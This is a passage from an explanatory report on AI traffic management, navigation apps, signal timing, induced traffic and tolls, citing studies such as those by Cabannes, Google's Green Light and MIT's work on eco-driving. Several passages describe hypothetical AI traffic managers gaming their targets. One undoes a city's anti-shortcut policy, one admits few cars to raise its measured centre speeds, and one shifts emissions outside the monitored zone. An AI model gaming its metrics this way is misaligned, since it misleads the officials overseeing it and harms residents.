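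Researchers call the ratio between total travel time at the user equilibrium and at the system optimum the price of anarchy. It is 80 / 64.7 = 1.24 here, and it can't exceed 4/3 on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Real roads slow down more abruptly. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, uses a standard formula:

travel time = empty-road time × (1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴)

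A road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at capacity and 34 minutes at twice its capacity. If travel times rise this way across a network and each driver takes the route that is fastest for them, total travel time can reach about 2.15 times the lowest possible total. This is a worst case, and a particular city may be much closer to its optimum.

Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye expressway, which fits Braess's example. But some people may have stopped making the trip, so the case doesn't show that drivers' route choices were the cause.

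### What navigation apps do to travel times

Navigation apps show drivers faster routes they might not have found themselves, which brings traffic closer to a user equilibrium. Traffic can reach that equilibrium even when few drivers use an app. In one of Cabannes's models, 20,000 cars can take a highway or either of two smaller roads, but drivers without an app always stay on the highway. Once 18 per cent of drivers use an app, all three roads take equally long and additional users gain nothing.

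Whether the equilibrium is an improvement depends on how people drove before. Cabannes compares two cases in a version of Braess's network with 100 cars. Apps produce the same traffic pattern in both, with a journey time of 3.75 units. If drivers without an app know only the route across the link, the journey takes 4.25 units before apps are introduced, and apps shorten it by spreading cars over the other routes. If those drivers know only the two old routes, the journey takes 3.5 units, and apps lengthen it by showing people the link.

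In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li, Cabannes and colleagues (2021), all of whom worked at Google, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City. They found that the app saved its users 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and 12.5 per cent when it gave them a different route. These figures cover only the app's users, so they don't show what happened to other drivers or to total travel time. The simulation also used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers expect larger savings in heavier traffic, but each diverted car also delays more of the others in those conditions.

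An app can also slow the network by filling one route while another has room. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes with limited capacity that share an approach road. In the model, some drivers follow the app, and the rest divide between the routes out of habit.

Suppose 2,000 cars arrive each hour at a choice of two routes, each of which can carry 1,200 cars an hour. Without a navigation app, drivers split evenly out of habit, so 1,000 cars take each route and no queue forms. Suppose also that one route is so much shorter that it is quicker even when full, and every app user takes it. A queue then forms on the approach road once more than a fifth of drivers use the app. If half use it, 1,500 cars an hour head for the short route, 300 more than it can carry. If everyone uses it, the queue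 grows by 800 cars an hour while the longer route stands empty.

Measuring the queue would not solve the problem if the queue is on the shared approach road, because it adds the same delay to both routes and the short one still looks faster. Toso and colleagues obtained similar results in a more detailed traffic simulator. They conclude that widespread app use is likely to make the network less efficient when most users follow the advice.

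### Traffic on residential streets

The best-documented field case is the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. Cabannes compared the eastbound freeway between Pasadena and Azusa with four parallel routes that Google Maps often suggested. On 10 March 2014, all five took nearly the same time between 4 and 5 p.m., as they would in a user equilibrium. Between 2013 and 2017, rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway grew by half at one exit and tripled at another. From 2014 to 2015, travel times on the side routes rose by about 20 per cent, or five minutes, while the freeway trip still took about 15 minutes.

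These figures suggest that people on the side routes lost time and freeway drivers gained none. According to Cabannes, new drivers may have replaced those who left the freeway, or too few may have left to make a difference.

The role of the apps is less certain. If five minutes was a 20 per cent increase, the side routes already took about 25 minutes, ten more than the freeway. The detour was therefore slower in an average rush hour, and it made sense for apps to suggest it only on worse days. Something other than the apps may have slowed those streets. Cabannes acknowledges that demand in the area also grew, and that detectors count cars without showing where they came from or were going.

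His thesis also gives figures for other towns. In Leonia, New Jersey, the mayor said traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017. Engineers design roads of that type for fewer than 6,300. A study in Pleasanton, California, found that 84 per cent of the traffic on one street in 2016 was only passing through the neighbourhood. In nearby Fremont, about 10 per cent of the traffic expected on the I-680 freeway during the 2019 afternoon rush was using two local roads instead. But Silicon Valley added 152,000 jobs and only 28,000 homes between 2014 and 2018, and many of the new workers lived beyond Fremont, so the city's roads would have become busier even without apps.

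Simulations can isolate the effect of navigation apps by changing only the share of drivers who use them. Thai, Laurent and Bayen did this in a model of Los Angeles in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (2017). As the share rose, the total distance driven fell, but many more drivers spent between 10 and 20 minutes of their trip on low-capacity roads, according to a passage from the paper in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). These roads normally carry so few cars that a small share of a freeway's traffic is a large increase. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) adds that ordinary main roads also carry diverted traffic less efficiently than freeways, because they have traffic lights and stop signs.

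Press coverage mostly describes the same movement off the main roads. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) analysed 90 news articles about problems caused by navigation technology. Of these, 59 described traffic diverted onto residential routes or shortcuts, and 21 involved heavy lorries, including one that got stuck on a railway line in an English village. Because the researchers searched for reports of problems, the articles show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

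In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from several navigation services. When all drivers followed these routes, cars used 4 to 14 per cent fewer road segments than when none did, and traffic moved towards highways and major roads.

The two groups of researchers made different assumptions about drivers without apps. In Cabannes's models, these drivers stay on the freeway, so an app can only move them off it. For the Italian cities, Cornacchia and colleagues multiplied the travel time of each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then gave each driver the route that looked fastest. Many of these drivers end up on side streets, and an app moves them back to the main roads. Real drivers probably fall in between, since regular commuters know the shortcuts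 and visitors follow the signs. Cornacchia and colleagues also requested routes for typical traffic, so their study leaves out the diversions around sudden jams that residents complain about most. They measured emissions, not delay, so the study can't show whether journeys became quicker.

Cities can make shortcuts less attractive, but doing so can slow traffic overall. Fremont added stop signs and speed bumps and retimed its traffic lights. In Cabannes's simplified model of the town, the best such measures raise the share of commuters who stay on the freeway from 80 to 85 per cent, but also lengthen travel times on both routes by about 4 per cent. Speed bumps slow residents as much as commuters. In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets to outside traffic at rush hour, but a state court struck down the restrictions that August.

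An AI traffic manager could undo such a policy without anyone noticing. If Fremont shortens the green on a local road to discourage commuters, a queue forms there. A controller that minimises queues at that junction will lengthen the green again. The road becomes faster, the apps recommend it to more people, and the controller lengthens the green further as they arrive.

### When many drivers receive the same advice

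Advice based on present conditions can be out of date by the time drivers act on it. Suppose two routes each take 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars that entered in the last ten minutes, and 1,000 cars arrive every ten minutes. With 500 cars on each, both routes take 15 minutes. But if an app sends everyone to whichever route was quicker in the previous ten minutes, all 1,000 cars take the same one, and a trip the app showed as 10 minutes takes 20. The app then sends the next 1,000 cars to the other route, which also takes them 20 minutes. Traffic keeps switching between the routes, and every trip takes 20 minutes when an even split would have kept it to 15.

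The effect is milder when fewer people use the app. If 300 of the 1,000 drivers follow it and the rest divide evenly, the recommended route gets 650 cars and takes 16.5 minutes, while the other takes 13.5. App users therefore have slower trips than drivers who ignore the app, who average 15 minutes.

Cabannes found signs of this when he simulated the I-210 corridor and raised the share of app users on one trip from 10 to 90 per cent. The simulated app updated its travel times every minute but did not predict how its own advice would change them. Above about 30 per cent, its estimates became less reliable because too many drivers took the roads that had looked empty. He chose one-minute updates because, he notes, an app that updated every 20 minutes would keep sending cars to a road that had already filled up.

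Many models of route choice can't show this switching. As *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) points out, they treat traffic as if it spread through the whole network instantly. The model by Toso and colleagues follows traffic over time, and they prove that it always settles into a steady pattern. But its drivers respond at once to current travel times, without the delay that causes the switching. Its steady pattern can also include a growing queue at the entrance.

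An app could reduce the problem by predicting the effect of its own advice, or by giving different drivers different routes. In the example, sending half the users each way would restore the 15-minute journey. This would be harder with several competing apps, because each would have to predict the others' recommendations.

### Queues that block the junction behind

Traffic signals can also move a delay from one place to another. Take two junctions 250 metres apart, both with a 72-second cycle. A queuing car takes up about 7 metres, so one lane between them holds about 35 cars. The first junction gives the main road 40 seconds of green and releases 20 cars per cycle. The second has a busier side street, so it gives the main road only 24 seconds and releases 12 cars. Each cycle leaves eight more cars between the junctions, so the lane fills in a little over five minutes.

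In what engineers call spillback, cars enter a junction on green, find no space beyond it and stop in the middle. When the side street gets its green light, its drivers can't cross. If their queue reaches back to another junction, it blocks that one too, and the jam can spread around a block until none of the queues can move.

The second junction passes only 12 cars per cycle, so drivers on the main road would arrive just as soon if the first junction also released only 12. That would free 16 seconds of green, enough to let up to eight more cars out of the side street in every cycle. A controller that minimises only the first junction's queue gives that time to the main road instead, yet it will appear to be doing well for the first five minutes.

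A road can start to refuse traffic well before it is completely full. Toso and colleagues use this formula for the flow that a crowded road can accept:

flow accepted = capacity × (jam density − present density) / (jam density − critical density)

Critical density is the number of cars per kilometre above which a road begins to accept less traffic, and jam density is the number at which all traffic stops. A lane with a capacity of 1,800 cars an hour, a critical density of 30 and a jam density of 150 accepts only 900 cars an hour at 90 cars per kilometre, and none at 150.

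To prevent spillback, a controller needs data on how much space is left on the road ahead. Max pressure control accounts for this by comparing each queue with the one beyond it. But it depends on sensors, and a camera that covers only the last 50 metres before the next junction's stop line can't show that the whole road is full. Surtrac sends the next junction a forecast of approaching traffic, but the first junction also needs data from the next one when the road between them is filling up.

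### Holding traffic at the edge of a zone

Up to a point, more cars in a city centre mean more completed trips each minute. Beyond that point, queues start to block junctions and fewer cars get through. Zone metering, also called perimeter control, uses the traffic lights around the centre to keep the number of cars inside near the level at which the most trips are completed each minute.

Suppose that when the centre contains 5,000 cars, 300 a minute finish their trips by parking or leaving, but when it contains 8,000, only 200 a minute do. Dividing the number of cars inside by the number that finish each minute gives the average time in the centre, which is about 17 minutes with 5,000 cars and 40 with 8,000. If the lights hold the other 3,000 cars outside and admit 300 a minute, the last driver waits 10 minutes and then spends about 17 inside. That total of 27 minutes is 13 less than the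 average time in the overcrowded centre.

The gain depends on how sharply traffic slows when the centre is too full. If 280 cars a minute still got through with 8,000 in the centre, the unmetered trip would take about 29 minutes and the last driver in the queue would save only about two minutes. In the simplified model of Copenhagen described earlier, holding cars on the motorways did shorten the average journey.

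People who live outside the zone do most of the waiting, while people who start trips inside it get emptier roads and no queue. Bus passengers also wait unless buses have their own lane. At 7 metres each, 3,000 cars in a single lane form a 21-kilometre queue, which can block junctions outside the zone and delay people who never intended to enter it.

A city therefore has to count the time people spend waiting to enter the centre. If it judges the manager only by speeds inside the centre, the manager can improve its score by admitting hardly any cars, like the controller that kept cars on the ramp. The city also has to decide how to divide the wait among the entrances. Admitting the most cars where the road is widest may give the lowest total delay, but people in a suburb with one narrow road and no railway could then wait longest every morning.

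### What independent measurements show

The people who sell or build these systems report most of the published reductions in delay, including Surtrac's. One reason for caution is that travel times went up under the adaptive signals in Surrey, British Columbia.

City Brain, which manages traffic in Hangzhou, a Chinese city of several million people, is probably the best-known AI traffic system, but a sound independent study of its effect on delay is hard to find. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) describes a test in which an ambulance passed 21 traffic lights and covered seven kilometres in about 14 minutes, instead of nearly half an hour. Clearing the way for an ambulance could save a life, but this was one run with one vehicle, so it doesn't show how the system affects ordinary journeys. Giving one vehicle green lights at a series of junctions is likely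 to delay the traffic that crosses its path.

iMOVE Australia's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026) tested 36 situations, including changed signal timings, lower speed limits and closed roads, in a digital twin, a computer model of a real road network. The predictions became less accurate during crashes and road closures, and the models needed regular retraining on recent data to stay accurate. The study can help a city choose what to try, but it does not measure time saved on the road. Its finding about crashes is a concern for route guidance, because that is when drivers most need good advice.

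A fair test has to cover every approach to the junctions, since shorter delays on the main road may mean longer ones on the side streets. Suppose new signals save 1,000 main-road drivers 30 seconds each but delay 600 side-street drivers by a minute each. The main-road drivers save 500 minutes in total, but the side-street drivers lose 600, so drivers as a whole lose 100 minutes. A trial that records only main-road journeys would look like a success, and it would also miss any longer waits for pedestrians.

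Switching the system on and off in alternate weeks on the same road is a better test than comparing one year with the next, which also picks up changes in jobs, fuel prices and roadworks. But drivers take time to discover that a road has become quicker, so a short trial of this kind may measure the time saved before extra traffic cancels it out.

### What central coordination can achieve

Many of these delays occur because apps and junctions operate separately, and each fails to account for its effect on the others. A manager that controls both signals and routes could account for these effects. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites simulations in which routes close to the system optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent. Individual trips were one to three minutes shorter, which is a worthwhile gain for a city but a small one for a driver deciding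 whether to accept a slower route.

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services can't reach the system optimum, because they can't force drivers to comply or predict who will. Some researchers suggest giving drivers less information instead, and Toso and colleagues mention earlier work in which this led to better traffic than telling drivers everything. In Braess's example, an app could leave the link off the map. This would work only until drivers found the link themselves, and they might then stop trusting the app's other advice. Tolls would give drivers a reason to comply without hiding anything from them.

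Coordination also has to respond as traffic changes. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach in multimodal transportation* (2026) simulated payments to travellers who combined shared vehicles with public transport. A scheme that adjusted its payments as conditions changed worked best. A simpler scheme would also have looked successful to a city that measured only the hour from eight to nine in the morning, when traffic moved faster, but congestion then took longer to clear and new jams appeared outside the usual rush hour.

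The manager would also need to know where people are going. Loops and most cameras count vehicles at one spot, but navigation companies can follow a phone for the whole trip. Cabannes wrote in 2022 that he knew of no traffic control centre in the United States or Europe with such data. France already required navigation apps to share traffic data, though records of individual trips reveal where people live and whom they visit.

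Driverless cars could remove much of the compliance problem, because a fleet follows the routes it is given. However, drivers who still choose their own routes can take advantage of the fleet's routing. If 3,000 of the 4,000 cars in Braess's example belong to a fleet that avoids the link, and the other 1,000 drivers all use it, the fleet's passengers take 70 minutes and the others take 50. The average is still 65, but passengers who compare the two times may well switch to their own cars.

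## How emission savings can be lost to extra traffic

Smoother traffic usually burns less fuel per kilometre, but it can also lead people to drive more. An AI traffic manager can therefore reduce each car's emissions while the road's total emissions rise. If 1,000 cars an hour each emit 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, one kilometre of road produces 200 kilograms an hour. If better signals lower the rate to 190 grams but attract another 100 cars an hour, the same kilometre produces 209 kilograms an hour.

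Published emission savings may refer to a vehicle, a junction or a whole city. A 10 per cent cut at a junction is a smaller percentage cut for the whole trip, because cars also burn fuel between junctions. The cut for the city is smaller still if only some junctions have changed.

Which pollutant the figure covers also matters. Carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a car emits it, but carbon monoxide, unburnt hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides and fine particles harm the people who breathe them, so a tonne emitted beside a school does more damage than a tonne on an empty motorway. *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization of Traffic Efficiency* (2025), a survey of coordinated signals, reports that stops at red lights raise carbon dioxide emissions by 11.5 per cent, and carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by about 16 or 17 per cent. Avoiding stops should therefore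 reduce these three local pollutants near a junction by a somewhat larger percentage than carbon dioxide.

### What a stop costs

When a petrol car brakes, its energy of motion turns into heat, and the engine has to burn fuel to replace it. That energy is half the car's mass times its speed squared, or about 145 kilojoules for a 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h. An engine that turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion needs about 18 millilitres of petrol to get back to that speed. If the car burns 0.2 millilitres a second while idling, one stop uses as much fuel as idling for a minute and a half.

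Timings that minimise delay may therefore burn more fuel than necessary. Suppose 1,000 cars pass through a junction. Under a short cycle, 700 of them stop and the average wait over all the cars is 20 seconds. Under a longer cycle, the lights change less often, so only 600 stop, but the average wait is 25 seconds. The short cycle wastes 12.6 litres of fuel on stops and 4 litres on idling, a total of 16.6. The longer cycle wastes 10.8 litres on stops and 5 litres on idling, a total of 15.8. The longer cycle therefore wastes about 5 per cent less fuel, even though drivers wait a quarter longer on average and pedestrians will probably wait longer too.

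A system designed to minimise emissions would still leave the single car on the side street waiting at its ten-minute red light. Letting it out makes six or seven cars on the main road stop, which uses about 117 millilitres of petrol. The waiting car would have to idle for nearly ten minutes to burn as much.

The best compromise varies from road to road. In a University of Idaho dissertation, Elbassuoni compared plans with different objectives for coordinating traffic lights along main roads in small and medium-sized cities. The road's speed and share of through traffic strongly influenced which plan produced the least pollution.

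Very high speeds and stop-and-go driving both raise emissions, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Transportation Systems Management and Operations*. In towns, a car cruising slowly emits more per kilometre than one cruising at a moderate speed, but it also accelerates less. Tettamanti, Varga and Rottenstreich (2025), in a paper listed by Google Research's *Green Light*, simulated lower speed limits on large urban networks and found that choosing the zones carefully could cut emissions by more than 10 per cent. A controller rewarded for average speed would be unlikely to find that saving.

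### Green Light's claims

Green Light is Google's system for retiming traffic lights. It estimates each junction's existing timings from the movements of phones running Google Maps and suggests improvements to the city's engineers, who decide whether to adopt them. A typical suggestion moves a few seconds of green from one phase to another or changes the offset between neighbouring lights.

Google Research says early numbers indicate a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions figure applies to junctions (Google, 2025). The two figures are roughly consistent, because Google also says that acceleration after stops causes half of the emissions at junctions, and cutting that half by 30 per cent would save at most 15 per cent.

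Google estimated the emissions rather than measuring them. According to a footnote, it averaged early data from coordinated junctions and entered them into a US Department of Energy emissions model, using one type of vehicle to represent all traffic. This is a substantial simplification, because stopping a 30-tonne lorry wastes 20 times as much energy as stopping a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed. Google wrote that it expected the numbers to change as the project grew. The project has since expanded from 18 cities in May 2025 to more than 100, but the headline figures are the same, and Google still calls them early.

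The test conditions also favoured the system. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the results came from 70 junctions, most without adaptive signals, and that Google had chosen junctions without complications such as bus and bike lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who is developing a similar tool, got 30 per cent fewer stops in a Michigan town, but he puts little weight on the figure because the town's old lights were timed using outdated traffic counts.

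Boston provides the closest thing to an independent check. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* describes an evaluation with INRIX, a traffic data company. At newly retimed junctions, delay fell by 13.5 per cent on average and unnecessary stops by 20 per cent. The city also estimates that each recommendation saves nearly 4,000 gallons of fuel a year, which would be about 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day, that is 2 millilitres of fuel per vehicle, or roughly one avoided stop for every nine vehicles, so the estimate is plausible. However, the California Air Resources Board's *Environmental Impacts of Congestion* warns that the usual procedures for deriving emissions from travel times, speeds and stops may not be accurate.

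Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, gives a fuller account in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. The city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse. He says delay at modified junctions fell by 13 per cent on average. If that figure leaves out the reversed changes, and those changes would have had no effect on delay, the average across all the locations would be nearer 9 per cent. Some of the gains came from finding broken detectors and wrongly configured signal plans, which a good maintenance crew could also have spotted.

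### Eco-driving across three cities

A city can help cars approach traffic lights more gently instead of changing the lights. In eco-driving, a signal transmits its timings and a semi-automated car adjusts its speed to avoid stopping. A car that slows from 50 km/h to 35 km/h and then meets a green light keeps about half of its kinetic energy, while one that stops loses it all. The human drivers behind it also save fuel because they have to slow down with it.

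Earlier studies of eco-driving at traffic lights reported savings of 2 to 56 per cent, often based on only one or two junctions. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), simulated about 6,000 junctions in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. It varied the traffic, road layout, weather and vehicle types to create about a million scenarios, and used reinforcement learning to train the cars. The reward combined speed with penalties for stopping and for carbon dioxide.

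With every vehicle taking part, carbon dioxide emissions at junctions fell by 11 to 22 per cent, depending on the city. They fell more in Atlanta than in San Francisco, probably because Atlanta's higher speed limits and longer approaches give cars more room to adjust. With only a tenth of vehicles taking part, the cities got a quarter to a half of the full saving. About 70 per cent of the benefit came from 20 per cent of the junctions, but these were largely different junctions at different levels of adoption, so a city that equips the best ones today may later find that others would have saved more.

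The researchers counted no saving in any scenario where eco-driving let fewer cars through, lengthened waits at the previous junction or risked overfilling the road ahead. They used ordinary human driving in those scenarios instead, so they regard their result as a lower limit. But they assumed well-timed fixed signals and pedestrians and cyclists who obey the rules. They also took traffic volumes from existing data, so the main result leaves out any trips that smoother junctions might attract. Standard indirect measures of crash risk were no worse than with human driving, although the researchers acknowledge that real drivers may react unpredictably to a car that slows down well before a light.

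The national figure is less reliable. Jayawardana and colleagues calculate that their savings would cut total American carbon dioxide emissions by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent, about as much as Israel or Nigeria emits. This assumes that the three cities represent the whole country and that 51.9 per cent of American driving takes place at junctions with signals. They reach that share by counting every mile on main and collector roads, including rural ones, where traffic lights may be far apart.

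Estimates of the possible savings differ widely. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that waste at junctions with signals accounts for up to 14.6 per cent of emissions from land transport. Scientific American cites a Congressional Budget Office report that attributes only about 2 per cent of American transport emissions to congestion. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a car that stops at a red light on an empty road wastes fuel without being in congestion. The higher figure is also an upper limit, which the researchers calculated by adding one standard deviation to the average saving in earlier studies.

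### From quicker journeys to more driving

Induced traffic can cancel the emission savings from better signals only if the signals shorten journeys, people drive more as a result, and the extra driving emits more than the signals saved.

Better signals often shorten journeys, but not by much. If a driver spends five minutes of a half-hour trip waiting at lights, a fall in delay like Boston's saves 40 seconds, about 2 per cent of the trip, assuming the city has retimed every junction along the way.

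There is good evidence that people drive more when driving becomes quicker or cheaper. Handy and Volker, of the University of California, Davis, list the likely responses. At first, people change their routes or departure times, switch from other forms of transport, choose more distant destinations and make new trips. Over the years, they may also move house, buy another car or open a business in a different place. Driverless vehicles could add trips with nobody on board. Drivers who switch to an improved road without travelling farther add nothing to total driving, so a traffic count on that road will overstate the increase.

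The best-known measurements concern new roads. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared American cities and found that driving on interstate highways rises by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in their lane length, an elasticity close to 1. For other types of road the increase is probably slightly smaller. The extra traffic came from existing residents driving more, from commercial vehicles and from people moving to the city. Little of it was diverted from other types of road. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* also reports an elasticity of essentially 1 for 545 European cities.

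### Signals are not new lanes

Retiming a signal lets more cars through a junction without building anything, so it should create the same pressure towards extra traffic. Information Age quotes a Victoria Transport Policy Institute review that compares traffic to a gas filling the space available. Congestion discourages some trips, and a traffic manager that relieves it makes those trips more attractive. But an elasticity for lanes can't be used to predict how much traffic a better signal plan will attract.

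The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* gives several reasons to expect a smaller effect. Measures such as ramp metering and signal timing save time mainly at rush hour, when most people are commuting and can't easily add another journey. They also speed up only part of a trip. A new highway can make distant land attractive to developers, but an extra ten seconds of green light is very unlikely to. Cities also tend to improve roads where they already expect traffic to grow, so some of the growth that older studies attributed to the improvements may have happened anyway.

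In Atlanta, the researchers compared roads before and after ramp metering and faster clearing of incidents began. At several places travel times barely changed. Where they did improve, there was no clear increase in driving during the following period of just over a year. Drivers may not respond to small time savings. But a year is too short to show whether people have moved further from work.

The study then used computer models to look further ahead. On a motorway corridor in San Diego, operating measures cut carbon dioxide by 2 to 9 per cent if traffic volume stayed the same. In a model of the San Francisco Bay Area that allowed people to change their trips, homes and workplaces, the change in regional emissions ranged from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. Combined packages that greatly reduced congestion still cut emissions slightly, but some weaker measures, such as ramp metering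 alone, slightly increased them. The researchers had to join separate models to get these results, and they warn that considerable uncertainty remains.

Only one of the tests dealt directly with signal timing. It used elasticities from a travel model of Portland, Oregon, and predicted 3 per cent more traffic along a road with better-timed lights. The extra traffic would slow journeys by just 1.2 per cent, so they would still be much quicker than before the lights were retimed. The prediction left out changes in car ownership and land use. It also measured travel time, but a road's total emissions can rise even when journeys stay quicker than before.

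There is strong evidence that new highways attract extra traffic, but little evidence that retimed signals do. Retiming a few junctions probably attracts too little traffic to measure. An AI traffic manager that shortened journeys across a whole city for years would be more like a new road, but nobody has yet observed one for long enough to know whether it attracts extra traffic.

### How much extra traffic cancels the saving

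The break-even point is easy to calculate. If emissions per kilometre fall by a fraction s, total emissions return to their old level when driving grows by

growth = s / (1 − s)

Traffic growth of 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1 per cent, would cancel a 10 per cent saving. That much extra driving is a lot to expect from better signals. However, Google's figure of up to 10 per cent applies only to emissions at junctions. If junctions account for 30 per cent of a trip's emissions, a 10 per cent saving there cuts the trip's total by 3 per cent, and growth of 3.1 per cent cancels it. The table uses the same 30 per cent share for the other cases.

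| Change | Saving on the whole trip | Growth in driving that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% saving on every kilometre | 10% | 11.1% |
| 10% saving at every junction | 3% | 3.1% |
| 10% saving at junctions that produce half of the trip's junction emissions | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Eco-driving at every junction, lowest city result | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Eco-driving at every junction, highest city result | 6.6% | 7.1% |

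The 3 per cent traffic growth in the signal-timing test would cancel almost all of a 3 per cent saving. The two figures come from different places, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even modest growth matters when the saving is small.

The outcome also depends on how much time the signals save for each gram of carbon dioxide they avoid. Suppose every 1 per cent cut in travel time eventually brings 1 per cent more driving, a response the Federal Highway Administration considers high. If new timings cut a trip's emissions by 3 per cent and its travel time by 2 per cent, driving grows by 2 per cent and total emissions still fall by about 1 per cent. If they cut travel time by 5 per cent instead, total emissions rise by almost 2 per cent. A plan that mainly avoids stops is therefore safer for the climate than one that mainly makes driving quicker.

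A city can protect the emission savings by giving some of the recovered time to pedestrians and bus passengers. If the signal timings free eight seconds in each cycle, the manager can use them for an earlier walk signal or a bus instead of a longer green for cars. Driving then gets only slightly faster, while walking and taking the bus improve. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that the more a city favours cars over public transport, cycling and walking, the more people are likely to drive.

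### What electric cars change

Electric cars waste less energy at red lights than petrol cars because their motors recover part of the energy when they brake, and they use very little power at a standstill. Better signals therefore save them less energy. In *Congestion and Emissions Mitigation*, Bigazzi and Figliozzi (2012) found the same for efficient vehicles in general. If retiming the signals on a route saves a petrol car 3 per cent of its energy but an electric car only 1 per cent, growth of only 1 per cent in electric driving cancels the electric cars' saving.

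An extra kilometre does less harm in an electric car than in a petrol one. Suppose the electricity for an electric car causes a third of the carbon dioxide per kilometre that a petrol car does. If a city's petrol cars had each cut their emissions by 3 per cent, about 9 per cent more driving would cancel the saving, provided that all the extra driving was electric. With a carbon-free power supply, extra electric driving would add no carbon dioxide while the cars were running, but it would still wear down tyres and add dust to the air.

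Most cities will have a mixture of cars for decades. Jayawardana and colleagues projected emissions in San Francisco from 2024 to 2050, with eco-driving adoption averaging 20 per cent. They found that eco-driving alone would cut the total by about 7 per cent, and that eco-driving combined with the expected spread of electric and hybrid cars would cut it by about 17 per cent. Gentler driving still reduces emissions from electric cars because American power stations burn fossil fuels, but this benefit will shrink as the power supply gets cleaner.

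### Moving emissions out of the monitored area

An AI traffic manager could meet an emissions target by moving traffic to places where nobody counts it. No city appears to have reported such a case, so what follows is inferred from how these systems work.

Suppose the emissions target covers only a city centre, and 5,000 cars a day drive 3 kilometres through it. The manager shortens their green lights until they take a 5-kilometre route around the edge. If each car emits 200 grams of CO2 per kilometre, emissions in the centre fall by 3 tonnes a day and the manager meets its target, but the detour adds 5 tonnes, so total emissions rise by 2 tonnes a day.

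Holding cars at the edge of a zone has a similar but milder effect. If 3,000 cars wait an average of five minutes each, they burn about 180 litres of petrol outside the boundary. Total emissions may still fall because the cars spend less time crawling through the centre, but the city's figures will overstate the improvement. Boston's experience suggests that some displacement could occur even without an emissions target. Franklin-Hodge warns that changing a single junction can shift queues to places with less room for them.

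Diverting traffic can also be the right policy. In Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's recommendations because they had set the lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential areas. A detour that adds carbon dioxide may still be worthwhile if it takes exhaust fumes away from homes and schools. A city therefore needs separate objectives for total carbon dioxide across the whole region and for the amount of harmful pollution that people breathe, wherever they live.

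Regional fuel sales and annual odometer readings would show extra driving and detours that a monitor in the centre misses, although electric cars would have to be counted separately. These figures arrive months late, so the manager could not use them to set traffic lights. It would still have to rely on estimates based on stops and speeds, and the city would have to compare those estimates with the regional totals every year.

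## How pricing and costs can defeat the economic goals

A toll can discourage the extra traffic that quicker roads attract. It also raises money, but the toll that raises the most is often not the one that saves drivers the most time. An instruction to improve "economic performance" doesn't specify which toll an AI traffic manager should choose, because the phrase could mean the road network's value to society, the operator's revenue, or the cost to taxpayers.

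Tolls can benefit society as a whole while leaving drivers worse off. *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?* (Cook and Li, 2024) used toll records from 2019 to model the morning commute on Interstate 405, near Seattle, where some lanes are tolled and the rest are free. Compared with making every lane free, the tolls left drivers $29,100 a day worse off, even after counting the time they saved, but raised $37,600 a day in revenue. Society therefore gained $8,500 a day, provided that the state returned all the revenue to the public in some form.

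Operators may also report several kinds of benefit together. TEXpress Lanes (2026), which describes privately run toll lanes in Texas, claims $25.1 billion in regional economic output, $18 billion in benefits to travellers and communities, and $314.1 million in shared revenue and other financial benefits for the state transport department. Only the last figure concerns public finances. Regional output figures usually include construction spending, which would count even if the new road saved nobody any time.

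### How express-lane tolls work

An express lane is a toll lane that runs beside free ones. As it fills, the operator raises the toll so that fewer drivers enter and the traffic keeps moving. On I-405, software uses data from detectors in the road to calculate a new price every five minutes, rounded to the nearest 25 cents, up to a maximum of $10. The state aims to keep the toll lanes moving at 45 mph or more for 90 per cent of tolled hours, not to raise revenue.

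Drivers see the price before they enter and can stay in the free lanes. Even those who rarely pay can benefit, because they can leave home later and pay only if traffic turns out to be bad. Cook and Li attribute $6,900 of the $8,500 daily gain to having this choice.

A private operator may have a different aim. In a typical partnership, a company builds the new lanes and keeps some or all of the tolls for a fixed period. Drivers pay for the time they save compared with the free lanes, so the company can earn more if the free lanes get slower.

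### Jam-and-harvest

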